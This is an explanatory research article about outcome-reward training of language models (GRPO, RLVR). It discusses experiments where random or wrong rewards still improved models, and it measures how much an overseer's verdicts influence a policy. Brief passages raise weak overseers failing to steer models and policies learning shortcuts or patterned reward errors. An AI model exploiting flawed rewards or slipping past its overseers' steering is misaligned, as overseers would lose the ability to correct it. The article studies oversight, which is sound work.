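# What reward-insensitive reasoning training implies for oversight by outcome rewards

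## Outcome supervision and the argument from corrupted rewards

Outcome supervision trains a language model using feedback on only the final result of a response, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, not the steps that led to it. Most openly available reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, get much of their skill from this method. In 2025, researchers found that some language models improve at mathematics almost as much with random or wrong feedback as with accurate feedback. This matters for supervising AI systems generally, because if the accuracy of feedback makes little difference to the trained model, whoever gives the feedback may have little influence over what the model becomes.

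An *overseer* here is anything that judges a model's responses, such as a person, an answer key, a suite of software tests or another model. A *verdict* is its judgment of one response, usually 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the overseer is a computer program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such programs. It traces the term RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The verdicts take little computation and need no human annotators, and many researchers assumed that they would be hard for a model to game.

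### From verdicts to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling from them. It therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and the model before reinforcement learning the *base model*. The base model's *prior* is the set of behaviours, and their probabilities, that it has at the start of training.

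In each round of training, the software samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy, and the overseer scores each one. The software then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-scored responses more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely, and moves on to other prompts with the adjusted policy. Because the policy never receives a model solution to copy, training can only strengthen or weaken what it has written itself, which is why the prior matters so much in what follows.

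The most common recipe for the adjustment is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO does without that second model and measures each response against the others in its group. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of response i is

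Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response and a negative one lowers it, by more the further the advantage lies from zero. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching. Once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set proportion in the direction of the advantage, GRPO stops pushing it (this is *clipping*), and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a fixed reference model.

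Suppose the policy writes eight responses to an algebra problem and the answer key accepts three. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about 1.29, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. If the key had accepted only one response, that response would have received 2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so training reinforces an accepted response much more strongly when few others are accepted.

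When verdicts are 1 or 0, the overseer affects this calculation only by splitting the group into accepted and rejected responses. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, does not change the advantages. Reversing every verdict reverses the sign of every advantage, so training would suppress the three correct responses and promote the five wrong ones. It would therefore seem that bad verdicts should produce a worse model, and that verdicts from a coin toss should move the policy back and forth with little net change.

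When all the verdicts in a group agree, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. Whether the overseer accepted all eight responses or none, the group then contributes nothing to the update except through the penalty for drift, if the recipe includes one. (Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such groups are common even when the overseer makes no mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi note, and some versions of GRPO discard them. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, an accurate overseer's verdicts on a group of eight are split with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.5 that is 99%, at p = 0.01 about 8%, and at p = 0.001 less than 1%. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, therefore sampled 16 responses to each candidate problem before training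 and kept only the problems that the model got right at least once and at most 15 times. Verdicts decided by coin toss are split in 99% of groups of eight whatever the problem, so they keep moving the policy even on questions that it always or never answers correctly.

Process supervision, the main alternative, judges the steps as well as the result. Under outcome supervision, every token of a response receives the same advantage, and a right answer gets the same reward whether its derivation was muddled or sound. In the process version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and the scores are normalized across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so a mistake in step six counts against the tokens in steps one to six but not against those that follow. This lets an overseer give much more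 detailed feedback, but it also has faults of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from a step-scoring model disappeared when the experimenters rephrased its responses, which suggests that the scoring model had been rewarding style.

### The argument

A *ground-truth reward* is computed from the correct answer. A *spurious reward* has little, no or even negative correlation with correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on both kinds. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 29.1 percentage points with ground-truth rewards and by 21.4 with random rewards.

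1. Training on corrupted rewards works nearly as well as training on accurate ones.
2. If changing the judgments hardly changes the result, the judgments made little difference to it.
3. Judgments that made little difference transmitted little information.

Therefore, outcome supervision passes little of what the overseer knows or wants on to the trained model.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and it holds at most for some models on some problems. Shao and colleagues found that the spurious rewards that worked on Qwen models often failed on Llama and OLMo models.

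Premise 2 applies the logic of a placebo trial: if patients on sugar pills recover nearly as well as patients on the drug, the drug contributes little to recovery. Random verdicts are a good placebo because, as Oertell, Zhan and colleagues observe in a critique of the result, they carry by construction no information about the quality of the responses. But a placebo trial measures the drug's contribution to one outcome in one population. Two training runs can reach similar test scores by different routes, and a test score leaves out most of what an overseer might care about. The contribution of correct rewards can also vary with the model being trained. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, simulated GRPO training under several rewards, including a coin toss, the correct answer, and agreement with the most common answer in the group. Where the simulated base model's most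 common answer was right on 80% of problems, correct rewards beat the coin toss by 12.2 points, but majority rewards achieved all but 0.7 of those points without an answer key. Where the most common answer was right on only 35% of problems, correct rewards beat the coin toss by 34.8 points, while majority rewards did worse than the coin toss. Correct rewards therefore added almost nothing beyond majority rewards for one policy but a great deal for the other. These numbers illustrate the point but do little to test it, because random rewards change accuracy by at most 0.3 points in Gao's simulator, so it does not reproduce the effect from which the argument starts.

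Premise 3 depends on what it means for a verdict to transmit information. A related argument holds that reinforcement learning can teach a model very little because a long response earns a single yes or no, whereas ordinary training on text gives a signal at every token. Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), attributes versions of this argument to the philosopher Toby Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He replies that the few bits bear directly on the task, while most of what text prediction supplies is irrelevant to it. The argument from corrupted rewards does not depend on the number of bits. It infers that verdicts transmit little information from the similarity of the results, and it would be equally strong or weak if each verdict were a ten-page report.

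No author appears to have published the three-premise argument in this form, so it should be read as a reconstruction, though several come close. Shao and colleagues call random rewards "information-free" and take their results as support for the hypothesis that RLVR, at least at the computing scale of open-source projects, triggers reasoning abilities already latent in the base model rather than teaching new ones. For research practice, they recommend testing new rewards on several model families. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* adds that experimenters should run spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, went a little further in May 2025. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he called the findings "strong endorsements of the Elicitation Theory of post-training",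 where elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Rahman and colleagues come closest to discussing oversight. They remark that recent findings suggest the gains may come from something other than correctness signals, and that other kinds of reward will become necessary as models grow stronger than their supervisors. They do not combine these remarks to draw a conclusion about how much an overseer can transmit.

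### Two morals and a question of scope

People who accept the conclusion can still draw opposite lessons from it. The reassuring lesson is that if verdicts barely affect the policy, a weak overseer who marks many answers wrongly does no harm. The other is that a weak overseer cannot steer the model. Accepting and rejecting answers will do little to make a model reason honestly or stop taking some shortcut, because the prior has already settled most of what training will bring out. Both lessons rest on the same premises, so anyone who accepts that mistaken verdicts are harmless must also accept that sound ones are largely wasted. Errors also may not all have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger may stall its progress or ruin the policy. If so, verdicts can strongly affect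 a policy in at least some cases.

The issue becomes pressing once models outperform the people and programs that judge them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) notes that human feedback grows less reliable as AI systems grow more capable, yet systems that exceed human abilities must still be supervised. An overseer who can no longer follow a model's reasoning may still be able to tell whether a program runs or a prediction came true, so verdicts on outcomes are likely to be among the last forms of feedback left. Meanwhile, developers are extending RLVR from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where verdicts are less certain because the overseer is often another language model working from a list of criteria. The value of outcome supervision will then depend on whether models learn from correct verdicts and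 whether incorrect ones leave no lasting effect.

The argument may not extend to abilities that the base model lacks. The experiments behind premise 1 mostly concern mathematics problems of a kind that the base model could already solve some of the time. A random reward cannot bring out an ability that is missing, so any lasting improvement would seem to need verdicts that pick out the rare success. Some early evidence suggests this. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark that the model could not have seen before. Lambert also expects reinforcement learning at much larger scale to teach new behaviour. Lambert's post quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas on the programs that learned Go and chess to a superhuman standard from the reward signal alone, provided that the signal was clean enough. But even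 accurate verdicts rarely help when successes are very rare. At a success rate of one in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and a perfect overseer would give every response in those groups the same verdict, which would not change the model.

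## What it means for an overseer's judgments to inform a policy

Test scores, influence and information measure different things, but the argument from corrupted rewards equates them. An overseer can send a policy many bits unrelated to correctness, and a single bit about what the overseer wants can change everything the policy writes.

### Bits received

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The more predictable the answer, the less information it carries. If an overseer accepts a share a of the policy's responses to a problem, one verdict carries on average

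h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits, which information theorists call the binary entropy. An accurate overseer accepts the correct responses and no others, so a equals the pass rate p. Its verdicts carry 1 bit each at a pass rate of 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.011 bits at one in a thousand. The rare acceptance at one in a thousand carries about 10 bits, but it comes with 999 rejections that were almost certain in advance.

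A group of verdicts often carries less information than these figures imply, because several responses to one problem may share an answer. Suppose five of eight responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The answer key can then match only the 12s, the 15s, the 9 or none of them. These four possible patterns of verdicts carry at most 2 bits, not 8. Once a verdict has shown that 12 is correct, later verdicts on the same problem add no information about the answer.

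The number of bits received cannot be a good measure of what an overseer contributes. A coin toss always carries one full bit, however hard the problem is, which is more than a perfect answer key provides at any pass rate except 50%.

### Information about correctness

Write R for the verdict on a response and C for whether the response is correct. The *mutual information* I(R; C) is the average reduction in uncertainty about C that comes from seeing R. If the overseer accepts a share α of correct responses and a share β of incorrect ones, its overall acceptance rate is a = pα + (1 − p)β, and

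I(R; C) = h(a) − p·h(α) − (1 − p)·h(β).

The table gives both quantities, in bits per verdict, for four overseers.

| Overseer | Received, pass rate 50% | About correctness, pass rate 50% | Received, pass rate 5% | About correctness, pass rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer key | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Wrong on a random 10% of responses | 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
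| Answer key with every verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On the harder problem, the overseer with a 10% error rate sends twice as many bits as the answer key but fewer than half as many about correctness. It accepts 14% of responses there, and about two-thirds of those are wrong. (Random errors of this kind largely cancel over many verdicts, so a low figure per verdict need not mean a badly trained policy.)

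The reversed key is as informative as the accurate one, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. GRPO cannot undo it, so it pushes the policy towards wrong answers. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could recover from the verdicts, which may be far more than a particular training method uses. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that V-information, a separate measure, is based on the same distinction between delivered and usable information.

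The quantity that ultimately matters is how much of the overseer's knowledge ends up in the policy. Let K be the answer key, θ₀ the parameters of the base model and θ those of the trained policy. I(K; θ | θ₀) is the information about the key that the trained policy contains beyond what the base model already contained. It cannot exceed the information about the key in the verdicts, because the key can affect the parameters only through the verdicts.

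The information that verdicts add can also be close to zero when every verdict is accurate, because the base model's own answers may already reveal most of the answer key, as in Gao's simulated case where majority rewards nearly matched correct ones. If a policy has a pass rate of 50%, but the agreement among its answers predicts the verdict 95% of the time, the verdict adds at most h(0.05), or 0.29 bits, to the prediction. In a group of eight answers with five successes, GRPO reinforces each success equally strongly whether or not the verdict was predictable. A policy can therefore go from solving a problem five times in eight to solving it every time without gaining any information about which answer is right.

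### Causal influence

Suppose that overseers A and B disagree about some responses, and that an experimenter trains one copy of the same base model under each of them on the same prompts. Call the resulting policies π_A and π_B. If d is a distance between two policies' responses to a prompt, then

influence(A, B) = average of d(π_A, π_B) − average of d(π_A, π_A′),

where both averages run over prompts and π_A′ is another copy trained under A with a different random seed. The subtraction removes differences that would have arisen without any disagreement.

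A standard choice for d is total variation distance, which is 0 when two policies give every response the same probability and 1 when they have no possible response in common. But over responses of a thousand tokens, slight differences compound, so almost any two policies are nearly 1 apart. A more useful d is the difference in how often the policies show a specific behaviour, such as answering in French.

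If an overseer wants either every answer in French or every answer in English, and the two are equally likely before training starts, the overseer's intent is one bit of information. When the base model uses both languages equally often, the first verdict reveals which one the overseer wants. Later verdicts are predictable, but each group of answers containing both languages still pushes the policy further towards the chosen language, until it answers every prompt that way. An overseer with the opposite wish would have produced a policy that answers every prompt in the other language. The verdicts therefore have close to the maximum influence on the policy, even though they never convey more than one bit about the overseer's intent.

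Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin carry 10,000 bits, and training on them as rewards changes the model's weights. But two copies trained on different fair coins differ no more, on average, than two copies trained on fresh tosses of the same coin, so one coin has zero influence relative to another. Training on tosses can still change the policy relative to the base model, as it did for Shao and colleagues' Qwen model, but that change doesn't depend on what any overseer knows or wants.

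Reinforcement learning theorists made a similar distinction before reasoning models existed. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the field with communications engineering, where the goal is usually to transmit as many bits per second as possible. A learning agent needs bits only as a means to reward, so it should weigh the benefit of particular bits against the effort of acquiring them. A good "learning target", in the paper's terminology, requires only a modest number of bits about the environment but is enough for an effective policy.

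### Does one bit per episode make reinforcement learning inefficient?

The best-known estimate of how little information outcome rewards supply comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from an AI company. Its subject is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter, in their place. An adapter's *rank* determines its size. When the company trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with rewards for correct answers, a rank-1 adapter of about 3 million parameters performed as well as training all 8 billion. (The team avoided Qwen models because their pretraining data had already improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to isolate what reinforcement learning teaches.)

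The company had expected this on information-theoretic grounds. Supervised training on a text provides a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO learn from the advantage, which provides a roughly constant number of bits per episode (one complete response and its reward). Because an episode contains thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised training. The mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which at one bit per response gives 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million bits.

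The rule of thumb has since appeared in software manuals such as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which puts the figure at roughly one bit per episode. This figure is better read as a ceiling, because it applies only when the pass rate is near 50% and no answers are repeated. If every answer in a key of 10,000 problems were a whole number from 0 to 999, the key would contain only about 100,000 bits, and no number of verdicts could convey more than that about it. The adapter experiment also can't show how many bits the model absorbed, since 3 million parameters can store many times 320,000 bits.

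Toby Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar figures in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later on. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict learns less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and an agent working on a long task may learn less than one bit per million. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning still succeeds because it teaches narrow tasks in great depth, though it adds little breadth. He expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with more pretraining.

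Ord notes that his figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall well short of them under either method. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. Ord has separately argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing power to match the benefit of 100 times more computation when the model is used. Epoch AI describes the data on such scaling as thin in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

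Dwarkesh Patel bases his version of the argument on the pass rate. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, learning the correct answer conveys about 17 bits, while learning whether an attempt was correct conveys about 0.0002 bits on average. If, as Patel assumes, each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation, outcome rewards are informative only over the last small part of the model's improvement. It is then unsurprising that they seem only to elicit what pretraining has already made likely.

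The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because it sets the surprise of one particular answer against an average over acceptances and rejections. When a question has only two possible answers, a rejection gives the model as much information as a demonstration, since it also identifies the right answer. A demonstration does supply more information when there are many possible answers and the model has no idea which is right. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorize a random number between 1 and N. The results matched the theory's prediction that a model shown the number needs a fixed number of episodes, while a model told only whether its guess is right needs more as N grows. A random number is the extreme case, because nothing in the model's prior helps to find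 it.

In July 2026, Beren Millidge replied that the few bits are well targeted. Part of his evidence is a comparison of two ways to train on the same text. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses supplies a training signal at every token, so the bit-counting argument predicts that it should easily beat policy gradients on those responses. Millidge reports that it does worse. He attributes this to imitation also training the model to reproduce every incidental choice of words, which drowns out whatever made the response succeed. He accepts that the scarcity of bits limits how far reinforcement learning can take a model from its starting point, which is why it needs a strong base model. He also assumes that the reward specifies exactly what the developer wants. If it doesn't, bits that are well targeted at the reward may be badly targeted at what the overseer wants, and a policy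 that learns efficiently from verdicts will also learn efficiently from mistaken ones if the mistakes follow a pattern.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a few bits can make a large difference. They reduced the trainable part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 13 numbers, which adjust fixed combinations of directions already present in the model's weights. GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, whereas supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Four responses per problem over three passes through the data produce about 90,000 verdicts, but the trained policy can retain at most 208 bits of what those verdicts revealed about the answers, which is less than 0.03 bits per problem.

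Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Their result may not generalize, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation, which would make the gain less than four points. Averaged over six benchmarks that included competition problems, training the 13 numbers still achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model. All of these runs used accurate rewards, so they show how little the policy had to store but not whether the accuracy of the verdicts mattered.

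Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends the finding beyond mathematics. The group compressed the effect of RLVR on Qwen3.5-4B into a few kilobytes for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four, the proven lower bounds on the compressed models' accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy. But the compression relied on a richer signal than verdicts. The group first trained a teacher model with no limit on its parameters, then trained a small adapter to match it token by token. Training the adapter directly on rewards lowered the provable accuracy by about 15% on average. The information a policy needs to store may therefore be small but slow to learn from sparse verdicts.

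These results weaken the inference that a reward has little influence because it carries few bits. They leave open the narrower worry that a verdict may be too coarse to express what the overseer has noticed. *STRIDE* (2026) argues that one bit cannot provide the guidance a response needs, because a single 0 does not show where a derivation went wrong, or why. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the bottleneck to the scalar reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself, and proposes training on text that the environment often produces anyway, such as error messages and the details of failed tests.

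The overseer's own judgment may be a bottleneck as well. In a theoretical preprint, Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a chain from what a person wants, to what the person judges, to what the person reports. The information that reaches the learner cannot exceed the capacity C of the narrower link. If the learner must identify which of M equally likely targets the person has in mind, it errs with probability at least

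1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M,

with C in bits. For 1,024 possible targets and a capacity of 4 bits, the error rate is at least 50%. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot break through this floor. The conclusion applies most clearly when each target comes with its own piece of feedback. If one intention lies behind thousands of verdicts, as with the choice of language, even a narrow channel has time to convey it.

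### The correctness-dependent share

Experiments with corrupted rewards rarely measure bits or influence. They compare test scores, and a simple way to summarize such a comparison is the *correctness-dependent share*:

share = (gain with accurate rewards − gain with uninformative rewards) / gain with accurate rewards.

A gain is the test score after training minus the score before it. Shao and colleagues' Qwen model gained 29.1 points with accurate rewards and 21.4 with uninformative ones, so the share is (29.1 − 21.4) / 29.1, or about 26%. The other 74% of the gain did not require the overseer to know any answers. The share is 100% if uninformative rewards produce no gain, above 100% if they lower the score, and negative if they produce a larger gain than accurate rewards do.

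The share depends heavily on the starting score. Suppose accurate rewards add 30 points and rewards assigned by coin toss add 20, for a share of 33%. If 15 points of each gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, a better prompt would have given the base model those points before training. The gains would then have been 15 and 5, and the share 67%. The 10-point difference between the two kinds of training is the same in both cases, so a share is hard to interpret without it. When the gain from accurate rewards is close to zero, small measurement errors can produce almost any share.

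Even a carefully measured share reflects only how much accurate verdicts contribute to accuracy. Consider two overseers who use the same answer key, except that one also rejects any response longer than a page. Their policies might reach identical scores, and each might show a share near zero when compared with coin tosses, while the policy trained under the length rule writes paragraphs and the other writes essays. The rule would have changed most of what its policy writes, but because the test does not record length, an observer would conclude from the low share that the verdicts hardly mattered.

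Comparing accurate rewards with random ones is the wrong way to measure an overseer's influence on a policy. Random rewards represent an overseer who knows nothing, but the main concern in oversight is usually an overseer who consistently wants or believes the wrong thing. Random rewards contain no consistent preference for the policy to learn, so a small difference in results between accurate and random rewards doesn't show how far a policy would follow an overseer whose mistakes had a pattern.

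### A disagreement test

An experimenter can measure influence directly by making two overseers disagree. Suppose a tenth of the training problems lack a fact needed to solve them. On these problems, overseer A accepts only responses that point out the gap, while overseer B accepts only responses that assume a plausible value and give a number. Both follow the same answer key on all other problems. The experimenter trains several copies of one base model under each overseer, with the same prompts and settings but different random seeds. The copies then answer new problems with missing facts, without further verdicts, and the experimenter counts how often each copy points out the gap.

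If copies trained under A point out the gap 85% of the time and copies trained under B do so 10% of the time, the overseers' disagreement has moved the behaviour by 75 percentage points. The two sets of copies might still score the same on ordinary mathematics. If the rates were 40% and 36%, and copies trained under the same overseer differed by five points, the test would have detected no influence. A third set of copies, rewarded by coin toss on the disputed problems, would show how training changes the behaviour without either overseer's guidance on those problems. If these copies pointed out the gap 12% of the time, B's verdicts would have barely strengthened the policy's existing tendency to leave the gap unmentioned, while A's would have worked against that tendency.

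The base model must show both behaviours at least occasionally, because A has nothing to accept if every response in a group assumes a value. Otherwise, the test would measure whether outcome supervision can create a behaviour rather than select between existing ones. The disputed problems also need a shared feature that the policy can recognize in new cases. If the overseers disagreed on an arbitrary list of problems, their judgments could affect what the policy memorizes, but testing it on new problems would not detect that effect.

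The disagreement must also show in the final result. Suppose overseer A wants each derivation to be honest and overseer B does not care how the policy reaches its answer, but both compare only the final answer with the key. They will give the same verdict on every response, so their influence relative to each other is zero, regardless of the model, the number of verdicts or the accuracy of the key. For their difference to affect the policy, A would have to judge the derivation, or set problems on which a dishonest derivation leads to a different answer.

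## Results of training on random, wrong and format-only rewards

Premise 1, that corrupted rewards train a model nearly as well as accurate ones, rests mainly on experiments by Shao and colleagues. They trained copies of the same base model with the same settings except for the rule for accepting responses, then compared the copies' scores on mathematics tests.

### The five rewards

The main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about seven billion parameters and which its developers had tuned for mathematical reasoning. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a dataset of mathematics questions with known answers. In each round the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and GRPO updated the policy eight times using those 1,024 responses. Shao and colleagues left out the penalty for drifting away from a reference model. They trained for 300 steps, and a run took about a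 day on eight A100 processors. The five rewards were:

- Ground truth: accept a response if its final answer matches the answer key.
- Majority vote: have the base model answer each problem 64 times before training, and use its most common answer as the key, right or wrong, for the whole run.
- Format: accept any response that puts something inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, where the model's standard prompt asks for the final answer.
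- Random: accept each response with probability 0.5, whatever it contains.
- Incorrect labels: keep only the problems on which the majority vote is wrong, and accept responses that match the wrong answer.

The incorrect-label reward discourages good reasoning less than its name suggests, because it rejects every wrong answer except one, as well as the right answer. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 20, and the base model answers 18 in 30 of its 64 attempts, 20 in 22 attempts and various other numbers in the rest. The reward accepts only 18, whereas a fully reversed answer key would accept every answer except 20. The reward therefore resembles an overseer who shares the model's most common misconception, which is arguably a more realistic kind of weak overseer than one who is always wrong. It also drops every problem that the base model's majority vote gets right, so any difference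 from the ground-truth run may come from the change in problems as well as from the verdicts.

### Results for the Qwen mathematics models

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500, the set of 500 problems mentioned earlier, with one attempt at each. The table shows how many percentage points each reward added. The last column shows how much of the 300-step ground-truth gain was lost with each of the other rewards.

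| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 | Part of ground-truth gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 28.8 | 29.1 | – |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 | 7% |
| Incorrect labels | 24.2 | 24.1 | 17% |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 | 26% |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 | 53% |

Only the 26% for random rewards is strictly a correctness-dependent share. The majority-vote key is right on many problems, so the 7% measures what a true answer key added to the model's own consensus. The 17% for incorrect labels is the most surprising figure, because an overseer who rejected every correct answer still obtained five-sixths of the gain, more than one who rewarded answers at random.

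The ranking depends on when training stops. At step 150, the format-trained policy was 6.4 points ahead of the one trained on random rewards, but by step 300 it was 7.6 points behind. The share for random rewards would have been 46% at step 150 instead of 26%. Some of this change may be noise, since the step-150 figures come from single checkpoints and the step-300 figures are averages over ten steps. But Shao and colleagues observed that random rewards took longer to work than the others, most of which brought large gains within 50 steps.

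The differences between rewards are also uncertain because the test has only 500 problems. If each score is treated as an independent sample, the 7.7-point difference between ground-truth and random rewards has a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 points, which puts the share between 8% and 45%. The 5-point difference between ground truth and incorrect labels has a similar margin and could be zero. Testing both policies on the same problems makes the comparison more precise than this calculation implies, but variation between random seeds makes it less precise. The gain from random rewards is far too large to be sampling error. Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with several seeds and found consistent gains, as long as they kept GRPO's clipping.

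Random rewards given with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 also raised accuracy, eventually by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the model didn't change, because a group contributes nothing to training when all its responses get the same reward. The model improved even at a probability of 0.001, where only about one response in each round of 1,024 is rewarded. In a typical round at that probability, about 63 of the 64 groups contribute nothing. In the remaining group, one response chosen by chance gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each.

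Shao and colleagues also tested one-shot RL, another team's method that trains on one problem with its correct answer. It added 26.0 points on MATH-500, only 3.1 fewer than training on the full dataset with accurate rewards. But the result depends on the training recipe. On the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, their version of the method reached 54.8%, while a model that the original team trained and released reached 71.2%. Shao and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from one term they left out of the training objective. If so, that omission lowered the score by 16.4 points, about twice the difference between accurate and random rewards in the main experiment.

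The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved on MATH-500 under all five rewards. Random rewards began to help it only after about 100 steps and added just 4.9 points on a second test from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For the 7B model, the text of the paper reports AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points from format, incorrect and random rewards, but these are probably a copying mistake because they exactly match the MATH-500 figures.

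The published figures changed slightly in the study's first weeks. The first release, which Interconnects dates to 27 May 2025, reported gains of 28.8 points for ground truth, 26.5 for majority vote, 24.6 for incorrect labels, 21.4 for random rewards and 16.4 for format, according to a summary from that week. Shao and colleagues labelled these as results after 150 steps, whereas the June version gives 300. The gain for random rewards is 21.4 points in both versions, but the June version's breakdown shows only 15.6 points at step 150, so the earlier label may not have applied to every run. The abstract of the 2026 conference version repeats the June figures for ground-truth and random rewards and omits the others. It is also more sceptical about the gains, stating that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

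### Other model families

Shao and colleagues gave the same five rewards to eight more models, and the results depended largely on model family. Ground truth, majority vote, format and incorrect labels all clearly improved the two general-purpose (not math-specialized) Qwen2.5 models. The 7B version started at 41.6% and gained an average of 30.6 points across ground truth, majority vote and incorrect labels. Shao and colleagues do not claim a clear gain from random rewards on either model.

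The two OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, improved significantly only with ground-truth rewards. The base model started at 9.0%. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had also learned to follow instructions from written examples, started at 21.4%, and format and incorrect-label rewards both made it worse. But when Shao and colleagues added a rule rejecting any response that contained Python code, the same two rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points. Choosing that rule required knowing that this model reasoned badly in code, but no knowledge of mathematics.

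The other four models were from the Llama 3 family and had three or eight billion parameters. Spurious rewards nearly always left them unchanged or made them worse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, did improve with ground-truth and majority-vote rewards, which both carry information about correctness.

With the same random reward and the same training problems, the correctness-dependent share is therefore about a quarter for one base model and 100% or more for models that improved with accurate rewards but not with random ones. The share depends on the base model as much as on the overseer, so it cannot be a general estimate of how much outcome supervision transmits.

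For some models the share is of no use. Shao and colleagues also trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, two from the Qwen family and one based on Llama. All three improved little under nearly all the rewards. The two Qwen models improved little even with ground-truth rewards, so there was almost no gain to divide by when calculating the share. Accurate and random rewards can perform equally on such a model because it has little left to gain from this kind of training, but a developer might take this as evidence that accuracy does not matter.

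### Problems written after the model

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder than MATH-500 and has new questions every year. Shao and colleagues tested their models on 30 questions each from 2024 and 2025 and averaged the scores over eight attempts. On the 2024 questions, ground-truth rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.3 points, format rewards by 10.3, and incorrect and random rewards by 10.2 each. The gain from random rewards was 33% smaller than the gain from ground-truth rewards, close to the 26% difference on MATH-500.

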